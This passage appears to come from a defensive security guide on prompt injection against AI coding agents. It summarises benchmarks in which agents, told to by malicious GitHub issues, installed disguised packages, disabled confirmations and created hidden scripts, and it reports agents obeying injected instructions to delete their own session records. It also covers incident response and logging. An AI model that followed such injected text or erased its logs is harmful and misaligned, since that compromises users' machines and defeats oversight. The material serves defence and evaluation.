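*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop on issues containing malicious requests. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 66.5% of runs. Daniel Vaughan's article about the study, also titled *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), shows that the rate varied widely by action. Agents installed a disguised package 96.6% of the time and changed settings to turn off confirmations 84.7% of the time. They created hidden scripts in 59.8% of runs and used up the machine's resources in 24.9%.

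The success rate was 79.2% on Codex, 66.5% on Cursor and 41.1% on Claude Code, but these differences reflect the models more than the products. The Codex rate equals the average for the two GPT models tested (84.8% and 73.6%), and the Cursor rate equals the average for those two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41.1%). We would expect this pattern if the product made no difference.

In every run where an attack failed, the model had refused the request or treated its source as untrustworthy, and the harness had blocked nothing. But the agents were working autonomously, so the harness had less opportunity to intervene. Daniel Vaughan argues that the sandbox in Codex's command-line version would have stopped these attacks. The study didn't test that version, and Vaughan's suggested network rules allow downloads from PyPI, the registry that hosted the disguised packages.

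Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* warns against treating 66.5% as a real-world rate. The 4,176 runs used one developer prompt and 696 variants of only six issues from two Python projects. Rewording the attacks made no difference to the results, which suggests that the variants are far from independent. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) argues that an agent's vulnerability also depends on how the user words the task, so results from one prompt may not apply to others.

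Other benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *RepoGuardBench* measures whether a defended agent can still repair code, but it focuses on locally run open-weight models. TrojanBench, from the *Trojan Horse* study, contains 384 poisoned projects.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IssueTrojanBench | Whether an agent carries out an unsafe request from an issue | Theft of secrets, and differently worded requests from the developer |
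| CodeIPI | Resistance, task completion and whether the agent reports the attack | The permission checks and network rules of a commercial product |
| TrojanBench | Whether malicious code hidden in a project has its intended effect | How often a typical attack works, since it includes only attacks that had already succeeded |
| RepoGuardBench | Successful repairs and resistance to injection, with eight simple defences | Commercial agents |

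CodeIPI has only five or ten tests for each entry point. Sonnet 4 resisted all ten injections in README files, but with so few trials, the true success rate of these attacks could be as high as 26%. The newer Sonnet 4.6 resisted nine of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These benchmarks are useful for choosing a model and finding ideas for attacks, but they can't replace a test of a team's own setup, because none covers that team's mix of credentials, permissions and network rules.

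### Questions about a vendor's figure

A vendor that reports a 0.5% attack success rate may be describing a strong defence or a weak one. If 0.5% is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. If it is the share of targets that fell after 200 attempts each, the result is much better. A buyer should ask:

- Did an attack count as successful when the model proposed the action, when the harness executed it or when data arrived at the attacker's server?
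- How many different attacks did the testers use, and could they adapt them to this defence?
- Which entry points did the test cover?
- Which versions of the model and harness did it use, did anyone approve actions, and could a fallback model take over?
- How much ordinary work could the agent still do with the defence switched on?

A figure without these answers can still help a vendor track its progress from one version to the next, but a buyer can't use it to judge how safe their own setup will be.

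### Responding to a leak

If a canary token raises an alarm, or a developer finds a real key in a public commit, the response should follow this order unless malware has run on the machine:

1. **Stop the agent.** End its session, cancel its pipeline jobs and disable any workflow that could restart it. Disconnect the affected machine from the network but leave it on, because its memory may hold evidence.
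2. **Revoke and replace every credential the agent could reach.** Work from the inventory instead of guessing which ones the attacker took. Creating a new key doesn't necessarily cancel the old one, so check that the service now refuses it. Cline's maintainers deleted the wrong npm token, and an attacker later used the one they had missed.
3. **Search for planted hooks and changed instruction files.** Look in the home folder as well as the project, including every repository and branch that the stolen credentials could change.
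4. **Read the tool-call and network logs.** Find the text that started the attack, what the agent did next and where it sent data. Check each service's own records for use of the stolen credentials from elsewhere.
5. **Check published packages.** Compare every version in the registry with the team's planned releases. GitHub reports that attackers increasingly steal secrets in order to publish malicious packages and reach more projects.
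6. **Notify those affected.** Tell users which versions to remove, and tell customers what data the attacker could have read. Privacy law may set a deadline for informing a regulator. Publish an advisory as well, since the missing advisories for Comment and Control and Plugin4Shell left other teams without a warning.

On 11 May 2026, malicious code from a compromised npm package ran on Grafana Labs' build machines. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company replaced the credentials it thought were exposed but missed one. It later found that a workflow it had judged unaffected had been compromised. On 14 May an attacker used the missed credential to begin copying the company's repositories, and a ransom demand followed.

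The company suspended all its GitHub applications within about four hours of confirming the breach on 16 May. Replacing every credential the attacker could reach at the start would have caused more disruption on the first day, but probably less than the code freeze and weeks of review that followed.

The developer should search carefully for planted hooks because attackers put them in several places. Tenable, a security company, describes worms that search a developer's home folder for AI tools' settings and add hooks to them. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that used one stolen token to add settings files for four coding tools to every repository the victim could change. According to Akamai, such hooks remain after the developer uninstalls the infected package. The developer should inspect suspicious files on GitHub's website or in a plain text viewer, because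 opening the folder in an editor or coding agent could run the hook.

### When revoking a token sets off a trap

Some malware can do further damage when a developer revokes a stolen token, which is the usual response to a leak. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, found that ChainDrop, the npm worm of August 2026, installed a program that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the program ran a command supplied by the attacker. Nobody outside the attack knows what that command would have done. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reports that the command in a related worm in May deleted the developer's home folder.

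Marinho therefore recommends disconnecting the machine, preserving evidence and removing the malware before revoking anything. Disconnecting is safe because the program reacts only to a reply from GitHub. Marinho also advises rebuilding any machine where the malware definitely ran, since a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

This order gives the attacker more time to use the stolen credentials from another computer. If every infected machine is already offline, a team can reasonably revoke the credentials immediately from a clean machine and keep the infected ones offline until it has rebuilt them. That works well for a developer with one laptop, but a larger company may not know which machines are infected, so Marinho's order is safer there. Infinum, a software company, first warned all its engineers not to revoke anything, then scanned their machines centrally and found no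 infections.

The trap requires malicious code on a machine. If someone has only committed a key to a public repository, they should revoke it immediately.

### Why deleting a secret isn't enough

Deleting a key from a file leaves copies in the project's history and in any forks, and the service will still accept the key. Removing it from the history can prevent further copying, but only revoking it makes the existing copies useless.

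Many owners never take that step. When GitGuardian tested secrets from 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and a little over 64% still worked a year later. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian studied began outside code repositories, in services such as Slack and Jira, so searching only the code can miss a leak.

### Logs to set up in advance

A team can't reconstruct an attack from records it never kept. These are the most useful ones for a coding agent:

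| Log | What it should record |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | The full action, its time and session, the text the agent had just read, and who or what approved the action |
| Network traffic | Every destination and name lookup, the amount of data sent, and any refused requests |
| Credential use | Which credential someone used, from where and for what |
| Releases | Each published version, the account or workflow that published it, and the commit it came from |
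| Settings and instruction files | A hash of each file, and a record of every change |

The logs have to be somewhere the agent can't change them. In one attack, Fu and colleagues told agents to delete their own session records. Both models tested complied in every trial, even when the prompt included a general warning about unsafe instructions.

Detailed logs can also leak secrets. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login headers, cookies and any secrets in web addresses, but keeping the name of the connection, the policy decision and an identifier that links related events.

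The team also has to keep the logs long enough for an investigation to use them. At Grafana Labs, outside investigators finished 38 days after the malicious code first ran. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so any from that first day would have been gone by then. If the records are missing, the team should assume that the attacker took every credential the agent could reach.
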